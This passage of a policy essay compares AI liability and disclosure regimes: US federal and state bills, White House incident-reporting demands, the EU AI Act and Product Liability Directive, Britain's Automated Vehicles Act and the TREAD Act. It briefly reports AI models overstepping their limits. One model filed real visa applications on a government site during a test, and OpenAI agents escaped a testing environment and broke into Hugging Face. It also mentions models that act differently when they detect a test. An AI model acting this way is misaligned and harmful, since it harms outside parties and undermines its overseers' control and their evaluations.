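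A family could avoid this problem by arguing that the concealment was willful misconduct, which would remove the developer's immunity under either reading. To prove that, they would need the developer's internal documents. A judge might dismiss a case against an apparently immune developer before the family's lawyers had seen any, so immunity could also protect developers that had hidden something.

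### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois bill deals with much larger harms. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that it would protect developers from liability when their models cause death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This includes cases where a model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bill applies to "frontier" models, which take vast computing power or a great deal of money to train, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a page from the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. It would not cover the fracture software, which is not a frontier model and would not cause harm on that scale.

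A developer gets the protection if it didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and has published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website. The protocol sets out how the developer assesses and reduces risks, and the report gives the results of its risk assessments and what it did about them. A developer can skip both documents by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency, under which the government could examine its models. If it publishes the documents instead, nobody checks them, and Munis found no enforcement measure behind the public safety plan.

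The bill has a strange threshold that can make a developer owe less for a larger accident. If an AI agent shuts down equipment in several hospitals and seriously injures 99 people, they can sue under ordinary law. If it injures one more, all 100 have to prove intent or recklessness. At $1 million per injury, a merely careless developer would owe $99 million in the smaller accident and nothing in the larger one.

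Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Munis that a person's state of mind typically doesn't matter in the law on highly dangerous activities, and that intent involving AI would be very hard to prove. Weil, who wants strict liability for such harms, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

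Immunity may weaken deterrence little where developers couldn't pay for a catastrophe anyway. In Ramakrishnan's example of a $200 billion disaster, the developer bought only the basic safety regime under strict liability, and it would do the same with immunity. But negligence liability could lead it to buy the advanced regime. If immunity let it return to the basic regime without being reckless, it would save $40 million and the expected harm to society would double from $1 billion to $2 billion.

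The public may not learn much in return. A developer can conclude in a risk assessment that the danger is "low", as Anthropic did in August, without giving a failure rate. The largest developers already publish documents much like the two in the bill, so Illinois would be giving up a lot for disclosure it mostly has.

### OpenAI for, Anthropic against

OpenAI backed SB 3444, saying the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. It also told Munis that it hoped state laws would inform a national framework, and pointed to its work with lawmakers in California and New York on safety laws that carry penalties. These are reasons to want a disclosure law, but they don't explain why disclosure should come with immunity, unless OpenAI thinks the threat of catastrophic damages would keep models off the market.

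Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That is a slight overstatement, because the bill doesn't shield developers from liability for smaller harms or reckless conduct. Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans, create a system for reporting incidents, and make companies liable if their models caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death.

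The experts Munis interviewed doubted that SB 3444 would pass. According to BillTrack50, the bill went back to the Illinois Senate's Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, which usually means a bill has stalled. OpenAI later moved its support to another Illinois bill, SB 315.

### The White House offers leniency

The Trump administration has been inconsistent on liability. In a framework published in March 2026, it urged Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September, its officials were praising liability as the best guarantee of safety.

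Anthropic then got some indication of the response a company can expect when it discloses a problem. During a test, one of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, and by the end of August it had filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that Anthropic reported this to the government itself. The Super Intelligence Force responded to the company's disclosures with its October 9 demand for immediate reports. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

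Five weeks later the task force changed its approach. At a private White House meeting on November 12, officials recommended that agencies limit "regulatory liability" over cyber incidents for the next 12 months and possibly longer. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) attributes this account to an unnamed official, who said the old standards might be discouraging companies from sharing information. There was some evidence of a problem, since AI companies had often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months late, and in some cases only after outside researchers had found them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

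No official text of the recommendation appears to be public, and accounts differ on whom it would protect. Eastland describes an incentive for AI companies to report critical incidents. In *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), the French technology site LeMagIT also takes it to mean leniency for AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. But Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes limited liability for companies *affected* by AI-driven attacks, with at least 12 months of flexibility for those that voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in good faith. Constantin separates the two groups, describing reporting standards for AI developers and legal reassurance for banks, energy firms and emergency services.

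If an AI agent breaks into a bank, leniency for the bank encourages a victim to come forward, but leniency for the developer, while it encourages disclosure too, also reduces the penalty for letting the agent loose.

None of these accounts mentions private lawsuits, and the recommendation almost certainly does not affect them. Regulatory liability means fines and orders from agencies. An agency can waive a fine, but it generally can't cancel an injured person's right to sue under state law. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the meeting produced no rule and no new legal protection. A developer that reports a break-in may avoid a fine, while the victims' lawyers try to obtain the report. The 12-month limit weakens the offer further, because the agency will still have the report after the limit passes.

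Like the October demand, the offer doesn't cover error rates, so it gives the fracture software's developer no reason to publish its error rate of 2 in 100.

### A presumption instead of immunity

Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, proposes a narrower exchange. Courts would start by presuming that AI systems behave less predictably than people, and that nobody should use them for decisions with a significant possibility of hurting someone. A developer could overcome these presumptions with evidence, which would include:

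- a published analysis of how the model behaves, covering the ways it is likely to fail
- tests by independent parties on a representative sample of real uses, "without sugar-coating or obfuscation"
- the data and code behind the tests, which trusted outsiders could examine privately if they contain trade secrets
- a new review whenever someone wants to use the model for a different task

A developer that does this is "more protected from litigation risk", in Rane's words, but it doesn't become immune. Rane would allow safe harbours only in extraordinary or low-risk cases.

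For the fracture software, a representative sample would have to include about the same proportion of children as the hospital's patients, so the independent tester would find the 6 in 100 whether or not the developer wanted to know. A developer that refused to test would face the presumption against it in court. The nine-year-old's family would no longer have to prove what an unrun test would have shown, because the developer would have to produce evidence that it doesn't have. This fixes the worst fault of the RISE Act, under which a developer can be immune because it didn't look for its product's errors.

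Rane's proposal relies on the idea that a company becomes less responsible for a harm by making it more foreseeable. This works when the person who learns of the risk can act on it, as a doctor can, but it works badly for bystanders. Rane discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, apparently because its software didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. To shift any responsibility to the pedestrian, the company would have to show that it had warned her, perhaps with a label on the car. But a pedestrian who read that software was driving the car still wouldn't know which pedestrians the software would miss.

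A representative sample is also much easier to assemble for wrist scans than for a general-purpose model, whose developer can't list everything its customers do with it. The system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contain many analyses of how their models could go wrong, so Rane exaggerates in claiming that these companies publish none. The cards mostly lack independent checking, which Rane's proposal addresses much better than the bills do.

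| Proposal | What the developer discloses | Who checks it | Protection | What forfeits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Model card, model specification, guidance for professionals | Nobody, until someone sues | Immunity for errors in professional use, even careless ones | Recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud, or a missed update that causes harm |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Safety protocol and transparency report | Nobody, unless the developer takes the EU or federal route | Immunity for the largest harms | Intent or recklessness |
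| November recommendation | Cyber incidents and vulnerabilities | Unclear | Leniency from regulators for 12 months or more | Probably bad faith |
| Rane's presumptions | Analysis of failures and independent test results | Outside testers | A better position in court | Missing, unrepresentative or doctored tests |

### Accurate figures from poor tests

Both bills reward developers for publishing figures, but neither requires the figures to be reliable. A developer would lose its protection under the RISE Act if it published a dishonest figure, but it might keep that protection if it published an honest figure from a poor test. Suppose a developer tests its software on only 50 scans. If the true error rate is 2 in 100, it has a 36% chance of finding no errors. It could then truthfully report "no errors in 50 scans", and a hurried doctor might think its product better than that of a developer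 that spent more on a larger test and reported 100 errors in 5,000 scans.

A law could revoke a developer's immunity when a published figure turns out to be wrong, but it's hard to decide how strict the rule should be. Revoking immunity only for knowing lies would leave careless testing unpunished, while revoking it for any mistake would probably lead developers to publish long lists of hazards without numbers, as Anthropic did in its S-1.

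A legislature could take a middle course by having an independent tester repeat the developer's measurement. A result of 100 errors in 5,000 scans is consistent with a true error rate of roughly 1.6% to 2.4%. If the tester ran 5,000 similar scans and found 110 errors, the developer would keep its protection. If the tester found 200, chance couldn't explain the gap, and the developer would lose its protection without anyone having to prove what it was thinking. A report of no errors in 50 scans would earn no protection, because a test that small can't rule out an error rate of several percent. This approach wouldn't work for failures that are too rare to measure or for models that behave differently when they detect a test.

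### Protecting the report but not the conduct

Even when its card is completely accurate, an immune developer still doesn't make the $10 change. The best solution is to protect what the developer discloses without excusing it from liability for injuries, much as aviation reporting protects pilots but not airlines. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 similarly protects companies from liability for certain kinds of monitoring and for sharing information about cyber threats. EconoTimes reports that the Act is due to expire on December 11, 2026, while the White House is looking for ways to get companies to share more.

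The simplest form of immunity would keep a developer's published failure rates out of evidence, but the record of apology laws suggests that this isn't enough.

A stronger version would also bar punitive damages for any risk that the developer had accurately disclosed to the people who could act on it. The nine-year-old's family could still recover the cost of the missed fracture if the developer had been careless, so the developer would still save money by making the $10 change. But the family couldn't get punitive damages by showing that the developer knew about the 6 in 100, because it had told every doctor who used the software. The engineer's email would be much less dangerous to write. The developer would still lose sales by publishing the figure, and if it cares more about lost sales than about punitive damages, it will turn the offer down.

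## Disclosure required by law

A developer can turn down an offer of protection but not a legal duty to publish, so the duty also applies to developers with the worst results, who gain the most from silence. Injured people lose no rights under such a duty. The nine-year-old's family would see the 6 in 100 figure and keep its full right to sue.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, rests partly on this reasoning. In its findings, the legislature accepts that the major AI developers already publish safety frameworks, but objects that not all of them report in a way that is "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. Consistent reporting matters as much as the amount reported. If six makers of fracture software all had to report their errors on the same kinds of scans, a hospital could quickly compare them.

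The main objection to compulsory disclosure is that developers will run fewer tests if they have to reveal the results. In the scan illustration, for example, compulsory disclosure cut the value of a test from $5.11 to $1.00.

A law that requires disclosure could also specify the test. For wrist scans, a regulator could write a short rule requiring at least 5,000 scans and separate error rates for children and adults. The regulator might still choose the wrong test, and it would struggle to write a similar rule for a general-purpose model that both drafts contracts and looks for software flaws. Developers would also have a reason to pick the easiest test the rule allowed, so most proposals involve outsiders.

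An outsider can test a model directly or audit the developer's own tests. Direct testing is the stronger check, because an auditor may confirm that a company followed its procedures without learning how often the product fails. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would have independent organizations do the checking. The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so it would combine liability with compulsory testing. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep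 up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are already changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built on the same template, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as effectively a national standard. The laws apply to "frontier" models, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois law is SB 315, which OpenAI backed after SB 3444 stalled.

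| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Published reports | Safety framework, plus a report with each new model that summarizes risk assessments and their results | The same | The same, with machine-readable summaries |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
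| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | The same | The same, but the auditor sees the full text |
| Maximum penalty, including for false statements | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue under the law | The attorney general; employees, over retaliation | The attorney general | The attorney general |

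All three shorten the deadline for an incident report to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer that redacts something has to describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

None of the three laws requires a failure rate. They cover catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, so a model's everyday errors fall outside them. Even for catastrophes, a developer only has to summarize its results, and the summary can simply say that the risk is "low". The developer also writes its own framework and decides which assessments to promise in it. Because the developer can be penalized for breaking that framework, a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise very little. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)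 Act* requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", which may help slightly.

The ban on false statements is also fairly weak. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. If a developer thinks it has a 1 in 10 chance of getting caught, the penalty deters it only from lies that would earn it less than $100,000.

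Illinois requires an audit, unlike the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. The developer must let the auditor read unredacted documents but can forbid it to copy them or take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the same version to the state. However, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework. If the developer didn't commit in its framework to testing how often an agent attacks strangers' computers, the auditor may have no failure to report.

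The laws still allow ordinary lawsuits. A family can't sue a developer for breaking the disclosure rules, but it can quote a published report in an injury claim, as Adam Raine's parents quoted OpenAI's test scores. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but the exemption covers only the state's copy, so a plaintiff could still request the developer's copy in discovery.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the California approach as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents.

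### A break-in below the threshold

In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

California law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or bodily injury, one requires catastrophic harm, and one requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a thousand companies and did $900 million of damage without injuring anyone would probably not count. New York and Illinois use the same definitions, so their 72-hour deadline would not have led to an earlier report on Hugging Face.

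GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, victims, government testers and the AI companies' own announcements. Starting in 2027, California will publish an annual summary of the reports it receives, with names removed. Because the threshold for reporting is so high, the first summary may be very short.

### Whether the October demand binds anyone

The federal demand of October 9, 2026 covers every AI company and all "incidents involving their models", with no such threshold. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, in which the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force call notification "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation".

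The statement almost certainly creates no legal duty. A federal agency needs a statute or a contract to force a company to report something, and the statement cites no statute. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the accord that their chief executives signed in September. Stan reports that Trump has called that accord "morally binding", which suggests it isn't legally enforceable, since people usually use the phrase for promises they can't enforce. Curi and colleagues found nothing in the statement about how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be.

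Later events support the same conclusion. The task force adopted its charter on October 15. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it had started its 120-day work period, which will end in mid-February 2027. At the meeting, the task force discussed no new laws or rules and assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to design a reporting process, so companies had been ordered to report before anyone had decided how. The next day, according to Hoefer, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

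Developers may answer officials' questions even when the law doesn't require it. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize how the administration already handles new models. A developer that wants officials' goodwill before a release has good reason to cooperate. It also can't safely lie to them, because knowingly making a false statement to the federal government on an important matter is a crime even in a voluntary report, though staying silent doesn't carry that penalty.

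The same informal pressure has led companies to promise audits. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. If they do, the auditors will start a year before Illinois requires them.

### Europe's first route: accuracy in the instructions

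The European Union's AI Act comes much closer to requiring a failure rate. It puts duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices and software for hiring or credit scoring. Providers must identify hazards, reduce them, and judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. They make this judgment themselves, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable".

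But the provider also has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, along with the metrics used to measure it. Where appropriate, the instructions must cover how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The fracture software's manual would need something like "wrong on 2 of 100 adult scans and 6 of 100 children's scans". The developer would have some freedom to choose a less helpful metric, as it would under the RISE Act, but it could hardly leave children out.

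It also could not avoid the figure by skipping the test, because providers have to test their systems against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand. They must also use suitably representative data and consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. Many medical devices also need approval from an outside body, though the provider of a hiring tool can mostly assess itself. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €2 billion in sales could owe €60 million.

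These high-risk duties don't apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply to hiring, credit and similar uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products that EU safety law already covers from August 2, 2028. The second group includes medical devices, although the European Commission has proposed that most of these duties no longer apply to them directly. EU medical device rules already require manufacturers to manage residual risks and tell users about them.

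Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have separate duties to assess large-scale risks and report serious incidents to regulators, but not to the public. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but GovAI notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation of such incidents.

### Europe's second route: a claim in court

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) relies on lawsuits. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The directive covers injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property. It doesn't cover a business's losses, and a developer can't avoid this liability by contract.

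Suppose the developer launches its fracture software in France in 2027, and the software misses the nine-year-old's fracture.

1. The family shows that its claim is plausible. It produces the X-ray, the software's "no fracture" result and a second radiologist who can see the break. It doesn't have to prove a defect at this stage.
2. The family asks the court to order disclosure of the error rates on children. The court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by limiting who reads them. This is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, because most European courts have nothing like American discovery.
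3. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective. The developer can try to rebut this, but it would probably need the evidence it had just refused to produce.
4. If the developer complies, the family has the 6 in 100. It can argue that people are entitled to expect better from software sold for all patients with no word about children. A clear warning would help the developer, but the directive's preamble states that a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe.
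5. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if defects of that kind typically do. The doctor's own carelessness doesn't reduce what the developer owes the family.
6. The developer can still escape if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the software was under its control. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the company knew. Sorting scans by age takes an afternoon, so the defence would fail here. Member states can also remove it for certain kinds of product.

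The presumption in step 3 punishes a developer for withholding evidence it has, which could make it attractive to have none.

| What the developer has | What probably happens |
|---|---|
| Error rates by age, which it discloses | The family uses the 6 in 100 to argue that the software was defective |
| Error rates by age, which it withholds | The court presumes a defect |
| Test scans of children that it never sorted | The court can order it to compile the figures from the scans |
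| No tests on children | It has nothing to hand over, so the family needs other evidence of a defect |

The third row comes from the preamble, under which disclosure can include documents the defendant must create by compiling or classifying evidence it already holds. American discovery generally doesn't require a company to create a new analysis. But the preamble doesn't cover running new tests, so a developer that never collected children's scans keeps some advantage.

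The directive limits that advantage in two ways. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the family only has to show that one is likely, perhaps by paying an expert to run the software on other children's scans. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a provider that skipped a required test or failed to build in required logs could lose on this ground. These duties may not cover a companion chatbot that isn't high-risk, so its developer could still be safer not knowing about the product's risks.

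Keeping records also carries less financial risk for developers in Europe than in America, because most European courts don't award punitive damages. An engineer's frank email may help prove a defect there, but it rarely increases the damages. The directive gives developers a modest incentive to keep records, which will strengthen when the AI Act's postponed duties begin.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

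Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines the transfer of responsibility with the duty of candour. A company that wants the government to authorize its cars as self-driving must show that they can drive safely and legally, to a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. While such a car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat doesn't commit offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. That person must still keep the car insured, make sure children wear seat belts, and take over if the car gives a proper warning.

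In exchange, the company can be prosecuted for giving the regulator false or misleading information that bears on safety, or for withholding safety information it has a duty to provide. The penalties rise if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A manager whom the company has named as responsible can also be prosecuted, but has a defence if they took reasonable care. Cruise paid $500,000 under its agreement with American prosecutors after it left the 20 feet of dragging out of its written reports, whereas a similar omission in Britain could lead to a prison sentence.

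The Act also gives companies a reason to test, because a company with no evidence that its cars are safe shouldn't get authorization. The information goes mainly to the regulator, so a buyer may not see much of it. Injured people depend on this information less than they would in America, because a 2018 statute makes the car's insurer pay them first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

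Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. The government plans to bring in the full system in the second half of 2027, and in June 2025 it announced that small driverless taxi and bus services could start under permits from spring 2026. Nobody knows yet whether the threat of prison makes companies candid or only makes them have lawyers review everything they disclose.

### Twenty years of early warnings

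American carmakers have worked under a mandatory reporting law for much longer. In the late 1990s, treads peeled off Firestone tires, and many Ford Explorers fitted with them rolled over. Regulators eventually linked the tires to 271 deaths in the United States. Ford had already replaced tires in Saudi Arabia and Venezuela without telling NHTSA.

The public had not learned of the pattern from lawsuits either. *The New York Times* reported in 2001 that a group of plaintiffs' lawyers and a safety consultant had spotted it in 1996 but kept it from NHTSA for years, because they feared that an investigation that found nothing would damage their cases. Both sides therefore had reasons to keep quiet, which is a good argument for a duty to disclose that doesn't depend on anyone's legal strategy.

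Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000. Since 2003, it has required large vehicle manufacturers to send NHTSA a quarterly report that lists claims over deaths and injuries and gives the number of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and dealers' field reports. Manufacturers also have to report safety recalls abroad. They must report even a single claim that a defect hurt someone, whereas the state AI laws cover a single injury only if it resulted from loss of control of a model or unauthorized access to its weights.

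The system did collect the most important clue to GM's faulty ignition switch. After two teenagers died in a Chevrolet Cobalt crash in Wisconsin in 2006, NHTSA asked GM about the deaths, and GM sent it a state trooper's report. The trooper had noticed that the airbags hadn't deployed and that the switch seemed to have moved out of the "run" position. Those two observations described essentially the whole defect about seven years before the recall. In a 2015 audit, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA's staff had reviewed the report but missed the connection between the switch and the airbags.

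The audit also criticized the form of the data. A car can have more than 15,000 components, but manufacturers sorted their reports into 24 broad categories. Complaints about stalling and claims about airbags could easily end up in different categories, so an analyst might have seen two small problems instead of a single large one. Outsiders had little chance of doing better, because NHTSA treats warranty claims and field reports as confidential.

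NHTSA also relied on companies to report claims honestly. Honda left out 1,729 claims and notices about deaths and injuries over eleven years, and blamed data entry and coding errors, among other things. In January 2015 it agreed to pay $35 million for these omissions, about $20,000 for each missing report, and another $35 million for failing to report certain warranty claims. An outside auditor who compared Honda's legal files with its quarterly reports could have found the omissions in the first year.

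Early-warning reports also depend on someone complaining. A driver knows when her engine cuts out, but a patient may never learn that software misread an X-ray. If a law like the TREAD Act had covered the fracture software, its developer would have reported one claim, from the nine-year-old's family. It would have reported nothing about the other children whom doctors sent home after the software misread their X-rays, because their parents never found out about the error.
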